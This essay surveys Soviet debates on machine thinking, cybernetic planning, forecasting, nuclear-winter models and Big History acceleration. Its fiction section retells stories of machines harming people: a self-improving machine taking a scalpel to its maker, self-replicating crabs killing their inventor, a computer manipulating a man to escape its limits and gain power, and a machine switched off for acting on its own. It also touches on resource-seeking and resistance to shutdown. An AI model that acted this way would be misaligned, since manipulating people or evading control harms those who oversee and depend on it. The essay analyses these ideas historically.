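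The engineers Ivan Artobolevsky and Aron Kobrinsky argued that automata would solve more and more mental problems, but that their thinking would resemble human thinking less and less. Tondl supports them with an example from the history of tools. A stone hammer resembled a clenched fist, but a steam hammer does the job far better and looks nothing like one. Their claim is probably true, but it does not refute Kolmogorov, who had never required a thinking machine to resemble a person.

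Tondl's other, stronger objection is that "somebody is convinced that the machine thinks" does not entail "the machine thinks". The physicist Anatoly Mitskevich, who wrote science fiction as Anatoly Dneprov, turned this into a story, "The Game" (1961). A professor fills a stadium with young mathematicians and has each of them follow simple rules for passing on numbers. Together they translate a sentence from Portuguese, a language none of them knows. The professor concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. The American philosopher John Searle made much the same argument in 1980, with one man in a room full of Chinese symbols.

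Kolmogorov could have answered with a remark from his lecture, that no mathematical theorem sits in a single nerve cell. If a brain can understand Portuguese although none of its cells does, the mathematicians' ignorance of the language doesn't prove that the stadium as a whole fails to understand it. This leaves the argument unresolved. By Kolmogorov's example, today's language models think, since people discuss science and literature with them every day, and anyone who finds that absurd needs to say what else thinking requires.

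### Ilyenkov: thought belongs to people living together

Ilyenkov set out his view of what else it requires in a 1966 paper with Aleksandr Arseniev and Vasily Davydov, and for a wider public in *Idols and Ideals*. International Friends of Ilyenkov, in *Ilyenkov Texts*, lists the book as published in 1968 by Politizdat, the Party's political publisher. Maxim Spivakov's *Thinking Mould Spread on the Stones of Distant Planets* (2021) reconstructs the argument from the 1966 paper.

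Ilyenkov held that people, not brains, think, using their brains together with words, tools and habits that other people made. He called thought a function of the "body of civilisation" that individuals carry out. He argued that a brain cut off from that body, whether natural or artificial, would no more think than a telegraph pole would, or mould on the rocks of a distant planet. The mould example seems to be aimed at Kolmogorov.

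His favourite evidence came from a boarding school for deafblind children that Soviet psychologists opened at Zagorsk in 1963. Keti Chukhrov's *The Philosophical Disability of Reason* (2020) retells his story about Alexander Suvorov, a pupil there who later earned a doctorate in psychology. When a student asked how his mind could have developed without sight or hearing, Suvorov replied that he saw and heard with the eyes of his friends and of all humankind.

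Ilyenkov and his two co-authors saw two ways to build a thinking machine. Engineers could create a whole machine civilisation, which would compete with the human one, or they could give a single machine every organ through which a living person takes part in culture, including those of sexual love. They thought the second project was pointless, since people with those organs already produce thinking beings. They also denied that there was a fixed program to copy. On their account, real thinking begins when a person's way of doing things runs into a contradiction and the person has to rebuild it.

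In "The Mystery of the Black Box", a satire he included in *Idols and Ideals*, Ilyenkov imagined the first option. An engineer named Adam Adamych builds machines that learn and improve themselves. One of them, a thinking ear, eventually hears everything on Earth. Because space is silent, it has no reason to improve further, but its instructions still require it to. To escape such contradictions, the machines model themselves on an empty black box, which no contradiction can harm because it contains nothing. Chukhrov adds that they cut off Adam Adamych's head for thinking too much and replace it with a memory device. In Spivakov's account, they finally vote to destroy themselves, and the laboratory's records list an overloaded valve as the cause.

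Ilyenkov concluded that people who feared machine rulers were wrong about where the danger lay. According to the 1966 paper, which Spivakov quotes, capitalism was the one machine that had already escaped human reason and will. It was made up of millions of smaller machines, and was cleverer and more powerful than any individual who served as a cog in it. Ilyenkov also criticized the Soviet Union. According to Maria Dynkina (2024), in *The Technocratic Project of the Future and Its Critique by E. V. Ilyenkov*, he said that Soviet people had put the technocratic utopia of Alexander Bogdanov's novels into practice in their own country. Chukhrov stresses that Ilyenkov regarded artificial intelligence as an indispensable technical aid to thought. He objected to officials who wanted mathematics to replace argument about how people should live. In a later satire he mocked the cybernetician Viktor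 Glushkov, who wanted a national computer network to run the economy.

Veniamin Pushkin and Arkady Ursul gave a good reply in 1979. If society forms consciousness, as Marxists believe, then consciousness is the product of a system, and a model of that system might produce it too. Ilyenkov's own example of Suvorov supports them. Suvorov was deaf and blind but still joined human culture, so a full set of human organs cannot be necessary. Ilyenkov also held that much of human thought is stored in artefacts such as books, which suggests that a machine could learn to think from them without a human body or a civilisation of its own. Language models have developed in roughly this way. Ilyenkov could still object that they borrow their thinking from the people who wrote the texts, but children also begin by borrowing their thinking from others.

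His point about capitalism still holds. If a market can escape control without thinking, then proving that machines cannot think does not show that they are safe.

### Turchin's levels of control

Valentin Turchin (not the extinction researcher Alexey Turchin), a physicist and computer scientist who emigrated to the United States in 1977, treated the question of whether machines could think and replace people as part of the history of evolution. In *The Phenomenon of Science*, he describes evolution as a series of metasystem transitions, steps at which a new level of control arises over several existing systems. *Metasystem Transition*, on web3.lu, lists his chain of transitions from the first movement to culture, with examples.

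| New level | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Position | A cell swims instead of drifting |
| Irritability | Motion | It swims away when something touches it |
| Reflex | Irritability | An animal's nerves combine several signals before it moves |
| Association | Reflex | A dog learns to salivate at the sound of a bell |
| Thought | Association | A person decides to remember that a red light means stop |
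| Culture | Thought | A community teaches traffic rules and argues about them |

Each level keeps the ones below it and controls when they operate. Computing went through similar steps. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of Fortran, an early programming language. At first a program controlled the machine. Then programmers wrote a translator that produced such programs from Fortran text, which made three levels of control.

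Turchin defined creativity as going beyond an existing system of control. The first person to calculate a planet's position did something creative, but once there was a rule for it, the work was drudgery. He predicted that machines would take over each activity after people had found its rules, that people would move up to whatever was still creative, and that the boundary between machine and human work would keep rising. He expected fully automatic factories sooner or later, and thought machines would eventually design scientific experiments.

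Turchin was right about the direction, but he wrongly thought that people would first have to rewrite the whole language of science in a formal notation that machines could use. Language models work with ordinary prose. His theory also gives no reason why people should always occupy the top level. If machines began to choose research programmes and people only carried them out, that would be another metasystem transition.

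Turchin expected societies to go through the same process. He compared humanity to a single organism with science as its brain, and noted that science was growing about twice as fast as production, and production about twice as fast as population. He wanted science to guide society, but denied that it could choose society's supreme goal. Borrowing an example from an American philosopher, he wrote that however long people study a railway timetable, they cannot choose a train until they know where they want to go. This is close to the orthogonality thesis, since on both views knowledge alone does not supply a goal. But Turchin also thought that new levels of control change old goals. Animals pursue whatever satisfies them, whereas culture can change what satisfies people, and critical thought lets people ask what they ought to want. He applied this to people, but a machine that could revise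 its own goals in the same way would be much harder to predict than one that only pursued the goal it was given.

### Loss of control in fiction

Fiction writers thought about accidents with machines far more carefully than philosophers did. The Russian poet Valery Bryusov wrote about a revolt of the machines as early as 1908, but in Dneprov's stories machines cause harm without revolting.

In "Crabs on the Island" (1958), an inventor called Cookling lands on an uninhabited island with a companion, a supply of metal and one crab-shaped machine. The machine runs on sunlight and uses any metal it finds to build copies of itself. Cookling wants a weapon that will consume an enemy's equipment, and he leaves the design to natural selection. The copies differ slightly, and when the metal runs short, the crabs take one another apart and the better fighters leave more copies. They grow larger with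 each generation, until one of them kills Cookling for the metal in his teeth.

The science behind Dneprov's story was respectable. The mathematician John von Neumann had already studied machines that could copy themselves and pass on mutations, and according to *From Idea to Reality* he saw their evolution as a way to get complex automata that would solve real problems. Dneprov showed what could go wrong with this method. Cookling gave the crabs their purpose, as the editors of the 1968 anthology required, but this did not help him because selection favoured the crabs that got hold of metal.

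In "Suema", from the same year, an engineer builds a machine that can rewrite its own program. It reads, learns to speak and keeps improving itself. After studying human anatomy in books, it wants to see how a living person works, and it comes at the engineer with a scalpel. It acts out of curiosity rather than malice, because he wanted it to be curious and gave it nothing that would outweigh its curiosity.

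Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, the most widely read Soviet science fiction writers, mentioned a dangerous computer, the Massachusetts machine, which its makers switch off after four minutes because it begins to behave in its own way. Their late novels, however, are about people. In *The Beetle in the Anthill* (1979), an unknown civilisation has left human embryos where explorers will find them, and the security chief Rudolf Sikorski fears that the adults who grew from them carry a hidden program. When one of them, Lev Abalkin, goes looking for an object that might activate it, Sikorski shoots him. Neither Sikorski nor the reader ever learns whether the program existed, so he may have killed an innocent man, but waiting for proof might have been fatal. In *The Time Wanderers* (1985), a few people turn out to have superhuman abilities. They secretly identify others like themselves and leave,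 mostly because ordinary people no longer interest them, and humanity loses control of its future without anyone attacking it.

Soviet scientists read the Polish writer Lem as a fellow theorist. Berg and colleagues included one of his essays in their 1968 anthology, and a Russian translation of *Summa Technologiae*, his treatise on future technology, came out the same year. In "Friend", the story Kolmogorov liked, a giant computer that cannot move befriends a lonely man and gets him to fetch the parts it needs to extend its power over people. In *Golem XIV*, by contrast, the Pentagon builds a strategic computer so intelligent that it loses interest in both strategy and power. Sergeev and Sergeeva (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Humans*, class it as a neutral machine, neither friendly nor hostile, and recall that it finally vanishes. Lem thus supposed that a mind could outgrow the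 goals its makers gave it, unlike Dneprov's machines, which pursue theirs to the end.

Together, these writers had most of the parts of the later argument about AI risk. Suema improves itself, the crabs evolve by selection, and the computer in "Friend" manipulates a person to get round its own limits. But nobody worked out what would happen if each improvement made the next one faster, as Good did in 1965. Nor did anyone argue from the crabs that machines with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. Dneprov left the remedy to his readers, and no Soviet institute tried to find out how to build a Suema that would put the scalpel down. Philosophers were still debating whether a machine could think, although Cookling's crabs were dangerous without thinking.

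## Soviet forecasting: from planning the economy to steering the biosphere

While Soviet philosophers argued about whether machines could think, the mathematician Viktor Glushkov, director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, was designing a computer network to help run the economy. He regarded planning as largely a problem of calculation. By the 1980s Nikita Moiseev, at the Academy's Computer Centre in Moscow, had come to believe that nobody could command an economy or a planet the way an engineer steers a missile.

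### What Glushkov's network would have computed

Glushkov called the network OGAS, the Russian initials for an all-union automated system. His design from the early 1960s had a main centre in Moscow, up to 200 centres in large cities and about 20,000 in factories and offices. Enterprises would report what they made, stored and needed, and planners would use the figures to draw up a plan and adjust it as conditions changed. Glushkov also wanted electronic payments to replace cash, but the president of the Academy advised him to leave that out.

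Any such plan has to balance industries that use one another's products. Suppose making a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, making a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel, and final users want 100 tonnes of each. Steel output must then be 100 + 0.1 × coal output, and coal output must be 100 + 0.5 × steel output, which gives about 116 tonnes of steel and 158 of coal. For a whole economy the equation is x = Ax + y, where x lists the outputs, y lists what final users want, and A lists how much of each product is needed to make a unit of each other product.

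Solving this directly for n products takes about n³/3 multiplications. The BESM-6, the best Soviet civilian computer of the late 1960s, did roughly a million operations a second, so 2,000 products would have taken about 45 minutes and ten million products about ten million years. Because most products need few inputs, planners can instead guess the outputs, work out the inputs these require, correct the guess and repeat. With a hundred inputs per product, each round for ten million products takes a billion multiplications, or about a quarter of an hour, plus the time to read in the data.

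The arithmetic was therefore manageable, at least in principle, although no computer could work out y, the list of things people ought to have. Obtaining a billion truthful numbers was much harder than the arithmetic, because a factory that admitted it could manage with less steel would receive less. Rindzevičiūtė describes how the State Planning Committee (Gosplan), ministries and enterprises settled plans by informal bargaining, and how managers resisted automated accounting because it might expose their illicit dealings.

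Glushkov estimated that the plan would cost 20 billion roubles over fifteen years. When the Politburo considered it in October 1970, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, and the statistical administration, which already collected the country's figures, opposed it. The Politburo let ministries and factories build separate systems instead. These could be useful, and Rindzevičiūtė notes in *Systems Analysis as Infrastructural Knowledge* that Glushkov's institute supplied automated management for some 80% of Soviet pipelines. But ministries that guarded their own data had little reason to connect their computers, and in 1973 the country's computer centres still had no common network.

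### Forecasts and targets

In 1961 Nikita Khrushchev gave the Party congress production figures for 1970 and 1980 that are easy to check against actual output. The country was supposed to have largely built communism by 1980.

| Output | Figure for 1970 | Actual | Figure for 1980 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel (million tonnes) | 145 | 116 | 250 | 148 |
| Electricity (billion kWh) | 900–1,000 | 741 | 2,700–3,000 | 1,294 |
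| Oil (million tonnes) | 390 | 353 | 690–710 | 603 |

Every figure was too high, and those for 1980 were further off than those for 1970. The reason is hard to tell because the figures were both forecasts and orders. Steel output, for example, could have fallen short because the planners misjudged what was possible or because the mills did not carry out their orders.

In the 1960s Soviet forecasters tried to separate what was likely from what the Party wanted, and they borrowed some of their methods from the United States. *The political life of prediction* (Andersson and Rindzevičiūtė, 2012) connects the boom in forecasting with work such as the 1964 Delphi study by Olaf Helmer and Theodore Gordon at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. In a Delphi survey, experts separately estimate when something will happen. The organisers send back the middle estimate and the spread, experts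 with outlying estimates explain them, and everyone may revise. Because the answers are anonymous, the most senior person can't decide the result, which was attractive in a Soviet institute. However, repeating the rounds doesn't correct a mistake that all the experts share.

In Kyiv, Glushkov and Gennady Dobrov, who studied how science develops, asked experts to predict when an advance would come and to name the discoveries it depended on. A computer then joined the answers into a network. Suppose a new machine needs a material expected in six years and a theory expected in ten, followed by three years of design. The machine cannot arrive for thirteen years, and spending money to get the material sooner will not make it arrive earlier. If the experts give the material an 80% chance and the theory a 70% chance, and the two are independent, the chance of getting both is 56%.

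Igor Bestuzhev-Lada, who worked on social forecasting in Moscow, distinguished exploratory forecasts, which extend present trends to identify the problems they lead to, from normative ones, which start with a desired state and work back to the steps it requires. He did not think a good exploratory forecast had to come true. A forecast of a city housing shortage, for example, has served its purpose if it leads officials to build enough homes to prevent one. This view is sensible, but it gives forecasters an excuse for almost any error unless they state in advance what would happen without action. A Soviet Association for Scientific Prognosis held seminars on such questions, but it lasted only from 1969 to 1971.

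The largest official effort was the Comprehensive Programme of Scientific and Technical Progress, which the Academy and the State Committee for Science and Technology began in the early 1970s. From 1979 the government wanted it to cover the following twenty years, with a new version ready before each five-year plan. Specialists forecast the technology of each industry, and economists including Aleksandr Anchishkin worked out what this implied for labour, investment and growth. But ministries still bargained over the actual plan, so the forecast had little effect unless a ministry already wanted what it recommended.

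Accurate forecasts could also be unwelcome. In 1979 a commission under the deputy prime minister Vladimir Kirillin warned the leadership that the economy was heading for serious trouble, and Kirillin lost his post in January 1980. Official growth of national income fell from nearly 8% a year in the late 1960s to below 4% in the early 1980s.

The best Soviet forecast of the period came from the Leningrad climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who predicted in 1972 that by about 2019 the Earth would warm by roughly 1°C and the Arctic would lose about half of its perennial ice. Both predictions were close to what was later measured. Budyko had an advantage over the planners at Gosplan, who relied on figures that enterprises had reason to misreport.

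### Gvishiani and the East-West institute

Dzhermen Gvishiani did more than anyone to build institutions for this work. He was deputy head of the State Committee for Science and Technology and the son-in-law of Prime Minister Aleksei Kosygin. He founded Moscow's systems research institute, VNIISI, and chaired the council of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), an East-West institute in Austria. Rindzevičiūtė (2016) writes in *The Power of Systems* that IIASA's founders chose its cryptic name to avoid political attention. IIASA's rules excluded classified data, and its staff worked on energy, water, food and pollution.

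IIASA's best-known product was RAINS, a 1984 computer model of acid rain. Sulphur from Polish and West German chimneys fell on Swedish lakes, so a model of a single country or bloc would have been of little use. Negotiators later relied on RAINS to carry out a European convention on air pollution.

VNIISI mostly worked for Soviet customers. Its staff modelled a car factory, the growth of Moscow, and nuclear power construction, and built a system for the navy that helped doctors detect heart conditions. Secrecy hampered their work. The institute's journal published general theory in the 1970s and 1980s but hardly any of these case studies, so outsiders could not check whether the models had worked.

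*The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report by Donella and Dennis Meadows and colleagues for the Club of Rome, an international group of businessmen and scientists, modelled population, industry, food, resources and pollution together. It projected that, if existing trends continued, population and industry would grow past what the planet could support and then fall steeply before 2100. Soviet ideologists replied that these were the limits of capitalism, and no Russian edition was openly published until 1991. Specialists still took the method seriously. Moiseev had met Dennis Meadows and Jay Forrester, whose earlier model the American team built on, in Venice in 1971.

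Viktor Gelovani and other Moscow mathematicians treated Forrester's model as a control problem. They let a planner move investment into saving resources and cleaning up pollution, and found policies that avoided the collapse. This was a fair criticism of any claim that collapse was inevitable, but it assumed a planner who controlled all the world's investment and whom everyone obeyed. Moiseev still hoped for this kind of central control. According to Rindzevičiūtė, he wrote in an afterword to the 1978 Russian edition of Forrester's *World Dynamics* that computer simulation could provide a scientific foundation for world government.

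### Nuclear winter

Moiseev opened two laboratories at the Computer Centre in 1976 to model the biosphere. Vladimir Aleksandrov, who headed the atmospheric one, spent eight months in the United States in 1978, mainly at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. His hosts ignored instructions to keep him away from their computer, a Cray-1, and he used it to adapt an American model of the world's winds and weather. Since no Soviet machine could show the resulting video, he filmed the screen with a handheld camera and posted the film to Moscow. Moiseev took it to Novosibirsk, where specialists recognised a typical Siberian anticyclone in the film, and he accepted this as a sign that the model worked.

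In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested that smoke from cities and forests burning in a nuclear war would block sunlight. It would absorb the heat high up, leaving the ground dark and cold. An American group that included the astronomer Carl Sagan tested this with a model of a single column of air. Aleksandrov and his colleague Georgy Stenchikov had a model of the whole globe. Goure (1986), in *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986*, reports that its cells measured 12 degrees of latitude by 15 of longitude, with two layers of air above an upper ocean whose temperature could change. The grid had about 360 cells, the largest covering some 2.2 million square kilometres. The Centre's BESM-6 took about forty hours to simulate a year.

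Sources disagree about the size of the war they simulated. Rindzevičiūtė describes a scenario from the Swedish journal *Ambio*, with 5,742 megatons of explosions, 5,569 of them in the Northern Hemisphere. Goure gives the total as 10,000 megatons and cites Aleksandrov's explanation that the figure came from an early American draft. *About the History and Modeling of Nuclear Winter*, by Aleksandr Tarko, who modelled the ecological effects at the Centre, may explain the discrepancy. Its text describes the *Ambio* war, but its temperature maps are for 10,000 megatons.

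The first results showed temperatures falling by 15–40°C across a region stretching from Chad to Novosibirsk and from the Caspian to Sri Lanka. In Tarko's summary, the air over the northern continents cools by 10–50°C within fifteen days, the tropics reach freezing point in a month, and the climate is nearly normal again after a year. When Aleksandrov presented the work in Helsinki in September 1983, an elderly Finnish philosopher told Tarko that he had gone through the whole war without being so frightened.

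Part of the predicted cooling came from a mistake. Smoke and dust absorb some light and scatter the rest, and much of the scattered light still reaches the ground. Goure explains that Aleksandrov and Stenchikov took an American figure for absorption and scattering combined and used it for absorption alone, which made absorption about three times too strong. An absorbing layer with optical depth τ lets through a share e^(−τ) of overhead sunlight, which is 0.09% at their value of 7. In 1985 Stenchikov and an East German colleague reduced τ to 2.2, which lets through 11%, about 120 times as much, and the predicted cooling became less severe. Goure was writing for the US Defense Nuclear Agency and regarded the Soviet research mainly as propaganda, but he was right about this error and right that Soviet writers went on quoting the old results.

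Stenchikov improved the model in other ways. In *Numerical modeling of the nuclear winter taking into account of aerosol spreading* (1986), he let the smoke travel instead of fixing it in place. In *Numerical modeling of nuclear winter* (1987), Ganopol'skii and Stenchikov studied how the upper ocean cools and the climate recovers.

The Soviet and American forecasts were only partly independent, although Tarko still says otherwise. Both groups took the amount of smoke from the same Western studies, so their agreement could not confirm that amount. Moiseev admitted in 1984 that the amount of soot was the hardest question. But the Soviet team showed that severe cooling was possible in a model with continents, winds and a changing ocean, and American runs with a global model in 1984 also produced frost in continental interiors within days. Far more detailed models still give freezing summers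 over much of the Northern Hemisphere if enough soot reaches the stratosphere.

The work reached policymakers through people Moiseev knew. In September 1984 he and Ivan Frolov, an influential Party philosopher, published an article on it in the main Soviet philosophy journal. The following year "global problems", including the nuclear threat, entered the draft of the new Party programme, and the Party official Vadim Zagladin credited the scientists' conclusions for the warning that a nuclear war would have no victors. This is good evidence that the work affected doctrine.

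The effect on weapons is harder to establish. American analysts admitted in The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984) that they did not know what Soviet leaders privately believed. The physicist Frank von Hippel, once sceptical, later concluded that the Soviet modellers had strongly influenced Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to cut the arsenal. But Gorbachev also faced a failing economy and years of lobbying by other scientists, and nobody has shown that he would have kept the missiles without the model. Aleksandrov disappeared in Madrid in 1985 and is presumed dead.

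### Moiseev's guided development

Moiseev went beyond disarmament and contrasted steering the biosphere with the classic problem of cybernetics, shooting down a bomber. The gunner knows the pilot's goal, can use it to predict the plane's path, and stands outside the system he is trying to control. None of this holds for the biosphere. People have many conflicting goals, no authority can choose one for all of them, and whoever tries to steer is part of the changing system. Rindzevičiūtė adds that Moiseev rejected the idea that the Earth naturally returns to equilibrium, because it encouraged a false hope of control.

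He therefore proposed to replace targets with prohibitions, leaving people free to do anything except a short list of things that endanger human survival. He compared this with irrigation, in which channels direct the water without controlling each drop. He had already proposed such guidance (*napravlenie*) for the economy and now extended it to the whole planet as his version of Vernadsky's noosphere.

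Rough knowledge can be enough to set a safe limit, as an invented example shows. Suppose fish in a lake die if it holds more than 100 tonnes of a pollutant, and the lake clears between 5% and 10% of the pollutant each year. If discharge is steady, the amount in the lake settles at the yearly discharge divided by the clearance rate. Five tonnes a year is therefore safe even if the lake clears only 5%, and nobody needs to know the exact rate or plan the economy of the towns on the shore. Moiseev even preferred crude estimates to precise ones that gave false confidence.

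The towns still have to divide the five tonnes, and this is the weakest part of the argument. Moiseev thought that countries that could never agree on a goal might agree on what to avoid, since everyone wants to survive. But a limit on pollution or carbon dioxide costs some countries far more than others, and they will fight over it much as they would over a goal. Moiseev proposed international "institutes of agreement" to look for compromises, ideally under the United Nations, but did not say what would happen to a country that refused.

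Nuclear winter also shows how hard it can be to find the limit. Soviet spokesmen and Sagan put it at about 100 megatons exploded over cities. The American climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that no such limit existed. A larger attack in winter might change the climate less than a smaller one that set many cities on fire. A government that relied on the 100-megaton figure could have concluded that exploding 90 megatons was safe. Moiseev had rejected long-range prediction as a way of choosing goals, but he still needed some prediction to set the limits.

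### Whether the experts liberalised Soviet rule

Rindzevičiūtė argues that this kind of science liberalised the Soviet system from within. Officials who used models learned to accept uncertainty, self-regulation and limits on central power, and scientists gained a technical language for disagreeing with the Party without becoming dissidents. Systems analysts opposed some very large projects. In the mid-1980s VNIISI advised against putting more money into the Baikal-Amur railway in Siberia, and the economist Stanislav Shatalin reported that the country could not afford a high-speed line from Moscow to Leningrad. VNIISI and the Computer Centre, normally rivals, both opposed the diversion of Siberian rivers to Central Asia.

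The government continued the railway, did not build the high-speed line, and dropped the river diversion in 1986. Writers and many other scientists had also campaigned against the diversion, so the decision was not due to the modellers alone. Sparing the government an expensive mistake was a service to it, and so was helping a nickel plant at Monchegorsk raise its output, even though the plant's fumes killed the surrounding forest. On this view, the analysts received some freedom to speak in return for being useful, and they spoke mostly in reports that the public never saw.

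Robert Darst takes a similar view of the international work. He thinks the Soviet government joined environmental agreements to improve its image and only "projected cooperativeness", with no effect on policy at home. Rindzevičiūtė replies that he looks at the treaties and overlooks what Soviet scientists learned while working on them. Both can be right, because a government may send scientists abroad for cynical reasons and they may still return with different ideas.

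In his report on a visit to Vietnam in the winter of 1978–79, Moiseev summed up the local planners' attitude as a question: if people are disciplined enough to follow orders, "do you really need all that science of governance?" He found this lamentable, and objected to their copying Soviet planning blindly. Vladimir Khachaturov, a colleague from the Computer Centre who visited Cuba in 1978, was dismayed that the Cubans had not thought of using models to plan their economy, since the island was small and simple enough to model. Both men were doing systems analysis, but Khachaturov wanted central planning to work better, while Moiseev had begun to doubt that it could.

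The method gave doubters a salary, foreign colleagues and a respectable reason to say that the plan would fail, though it did not itself make anyone a liberal. VNIISI employed the young economist Yegor Gaidar from 1980 to 1986, and in 1992 he led the government's abandonment of central planning. Rindzevičiūtė concedes that Moiseev's own scheme offered liberalisation without full democratisation, since scientists would tell officials where the limits lay and the public would have no part in setting them.

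## Big History: accelerating evolution and the need for restraint

Moiseev wanted to give humanity a short list of prohibitions, because he thought nobody could steer the biosphere towards a chosen goal. Russia's Big Historians also argue for restraint, but they start from the dates of events in the history of life. They find that evolution has been speeding up for about four billion years and cannot keep accelerating for much longer, but they disagree about what comes next.

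Panov is a physicist at Moscow State University, Korotayev is a social scientist at HSE University in Moscow, and Nazaretyan was a psychologist. In *Середина XXI века* ("The Middle of the 21st Century"), Nazaretyan starts from evidence that the universe has moved steadily from uniformity and chaos towards diversity and organisation. Korotayev and LePoire, in *The Singularity in Big History*, argue that this trend is compatible with the second law of thermodynamics, by which disorder grows, because living things and societies maintain their order with a constant flow of energy. The Sun creates far more disorder in supplying that energy than life on Earth removes.

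### Diakonoff, Kapitsa and Snooks

Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, credits Igor Diakonoff, a historian of the ancient Near East, with pointing out in 1994 that social change had sped up exponentially since people took up farming, and that this implied a "singularity of history" in the near future. Diakonoff did not calculate how quickly the phases of history were getting shorter.

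Sergei Kapitsa, a physicist who presented a popular science programme on Soviet television, estimated in 1996 that each period of human development over the last four to five million years had been 2.5 to 3 times shorter than the one before. He was mainly interested in population, and did not expect the acceleration to end in disaster. In his book *How Many People Have Lived, Live and Will Live on Earth*, Kapitsa (1999) writes that humanity is going through an abrupt change to a new type of development, in which explosive growth stops and the population levels off. He called this the global demographic revolution.

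Also in 1996, the Australian economist Graeme Snooks extended the idea to all of life and put the factor at 3. Russian authors therefore call the resulting curve the "Snooks–Panov vertical". Snooks has since rejected their version of it. Harper (2020) reports in *Fresh Look at the Global History* that Snooks now argues the true trend of history is exponential, in which case it has no end date.

### Panov's list

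Panov treats the biosphere and civilisation as one continuous process. He divides it into phases separated by "biospheric revolutions", or phase transitions. In each revolution, life or society overcomes a crisis by taking a new form. In the oxygen crisis, for example, bacteria filled the air with oxygen, which poisoned many existing microbes, and organisms that could live with it took their place. The table gives Panov's list. The gaps in the last column run between the midpoints of successive date ranges.

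| No. | Transition | Panov's date | Years to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Origin of life | 4 billion years ago | 2.5 billion |
| 1 | Oxygen crisis | 1.5 billion years ago | 930 million |
| 2 | Cambrian explosion, with all modern animal phyla | 570 million years ago | 335 million |
| 3 | Reptiles replace most amphibians | 235 million years ago | 170 million |
| 4 | Dinosaurs die out and mammals take over | 66 million years ago | 42 million |
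| 5 | Many new kinds of ape | 24 million years ago | 20 million |
| 6 | First hominids | 4–5 million years ago | 2.7 million |
| 7 | First stone tools | 1.5–2 million years ago | 1 million |
| 8 | Fire and *Homo erectus* | 700,000 years ago | 300,000 |
| 9 | Standardised, symmetrical stone tools | 400,000 years ago | 275,000 |
| 10 | Neanderthal culture, with burial of the dead | 100,000–150,000 years ago | 85,000 |
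| 11 | Art, spears and snares | 40,000 years ago | 30,000 |
| 12 | Farming | 9,000–12,000 years ago | 5,000 |
| 13 | Cities, states and writing | 4000–3000 BCE | 2,750 |
| 14 | Iron Age empires, Socrates and the Buddha | 750 BCE | 1,250 |
| 15 | Beginning of the Middle Ages | 500 CE | 1,000 |
| 16 | Printing and manufacture | 1500 | 330 |
| 17 | Steam, electricity and the telegraph | 1830 | 120 |
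| 18 | Information revolution | 1950 | 41 |

The last gap ends in 1991, with the collapse of the Communist bloc. Panov added this further transition in a Russian version of the list, as Korotayev notes in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*.

Panov admits there is no exact method for choosing these events and offers the list as a hypothesis for discussion. He says any date could be wrong by up to 30% without affecting the result. Geologists now put the first great rise in oxygen about 2.4 billion years ago, well outside that margin. But correcting this date would hardly change where the curve ends. A few decades make no difference to the age of an event billions of years ago, so the end date depends largely on the most recent transitions.

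Panov describes the dates of all the transitions with one formula, tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ. Here tₙ is the date of transition n, T is the length of the whole process, α is the factor by which each phase is shorter than the one before, and t* is the date at which the phases would shrink to nothing. The best fit has α = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15.

Repeated division by 2.67 gives a rough check of Panov's dates. Dividing the four billion years since life began by 2.67 gives 1.5 billion, Panov's date for the oxygen crisis. A second division gives 560 million, close to the Cambrian explosion, and a third gives 210 million, compared with 235 million for the reptiles. Some later dates fit less closely. The sixth division gives 11 million years, more than twice the age Panov gives for the first hominids.

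Panov also applied the formula to the time before life. The first phase of life lasted 2.5 billion years, so the chemical evolution before it should have lasted about 2.67 times as long, or 6.7 billion years. A second method gives 5.5 billion. But the Earth is only 4.6 billion years old, and life seems to have appeared within 200 million years of conditions allowing it. Panov suggests that life developed on older planets and reached Earth on meteorites. If so, life elsewhere in the Galaxy should have the same chemical basis as life on Earth, which astronomers could in principle check. A simpler explanation is that the formula does not apply to chemistry before life. Panov calls the formula a description of the facts, not a theory of evolution, and warns against using it for serious predictions about the distant future.

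### Korotayev's re-analysis

Korotayev seriously doubted such lists when he first saw them, and he still objects to the choice and dating of many events. He came to take them seriously because of a second list, compiled by Theodore Modis, a forecaster in Geneva. It had 27 milestones, from the first stars to the internet, and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil used them in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the best-known book on the technological singularity. Modis and Panov did not know of each other's work. Korotayev compared their references and found no source in common. Only one event, the origin of life, has much the same name and date in both lists.

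Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, begins by turning the gaps into rates. In Panov's list, 120 years pass between the transitions of 1830 and 1950, so the rate in 1830 was 1/120 of a transition per year. Korotayev then looked for the end date that let a simple curve pass as close as possible to all the points. For the Modis–Kurzweil list he obtained

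y = 2.054/(2029 − t),

where y is the number of transitions per year and t is the calendar year. For Panov's list the result was y = 1.886/(2027 − t). In lecture slides also titled *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Korotayev (2020) gives the R² of the two curves as 0.9989 and 0.9991, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

Under the first formula, the rate rises tenfold whenever the time left until 2029 shrinks to a tenth. If 2.054 is rounded down to 2, the rate in 1829, with 200 years left, was 2/200, or one transition a century. In 29 CE, with 2,000 years left, it was 2/2,000, or one a millennium. Two billion years ago it was about one transition in a billion years.

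Kurzweil calls this acceleration exponential, but if the formula is right, it is hyperbolic. On the fitted curve, the rate took 1.8 billion years to rise tenfold, from two billion to 200 million years ago. If growth were exponential, the next tenfold rise would take another 1.8 billion years and would end 1.6 billion years from now. On the curve, it took only 180 million years. Korotayev also plots the logarithm of the rate against time, which would give a straight line if growth were exponential, but the milestones form a sharply bending curve. When he plots it against the logarithm of the time left, they form a straight line, as expected for hyperbolic growth.

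Korotayev is amused that Kurzweil printed a graph of a mathematical singularity only a few pages after his graph of the milestones without noticing that the two curves have the same shape. Kurzweil put the singularity in 2045, but the hyperbola fitted to the milestones reaches its singularity in 2029.

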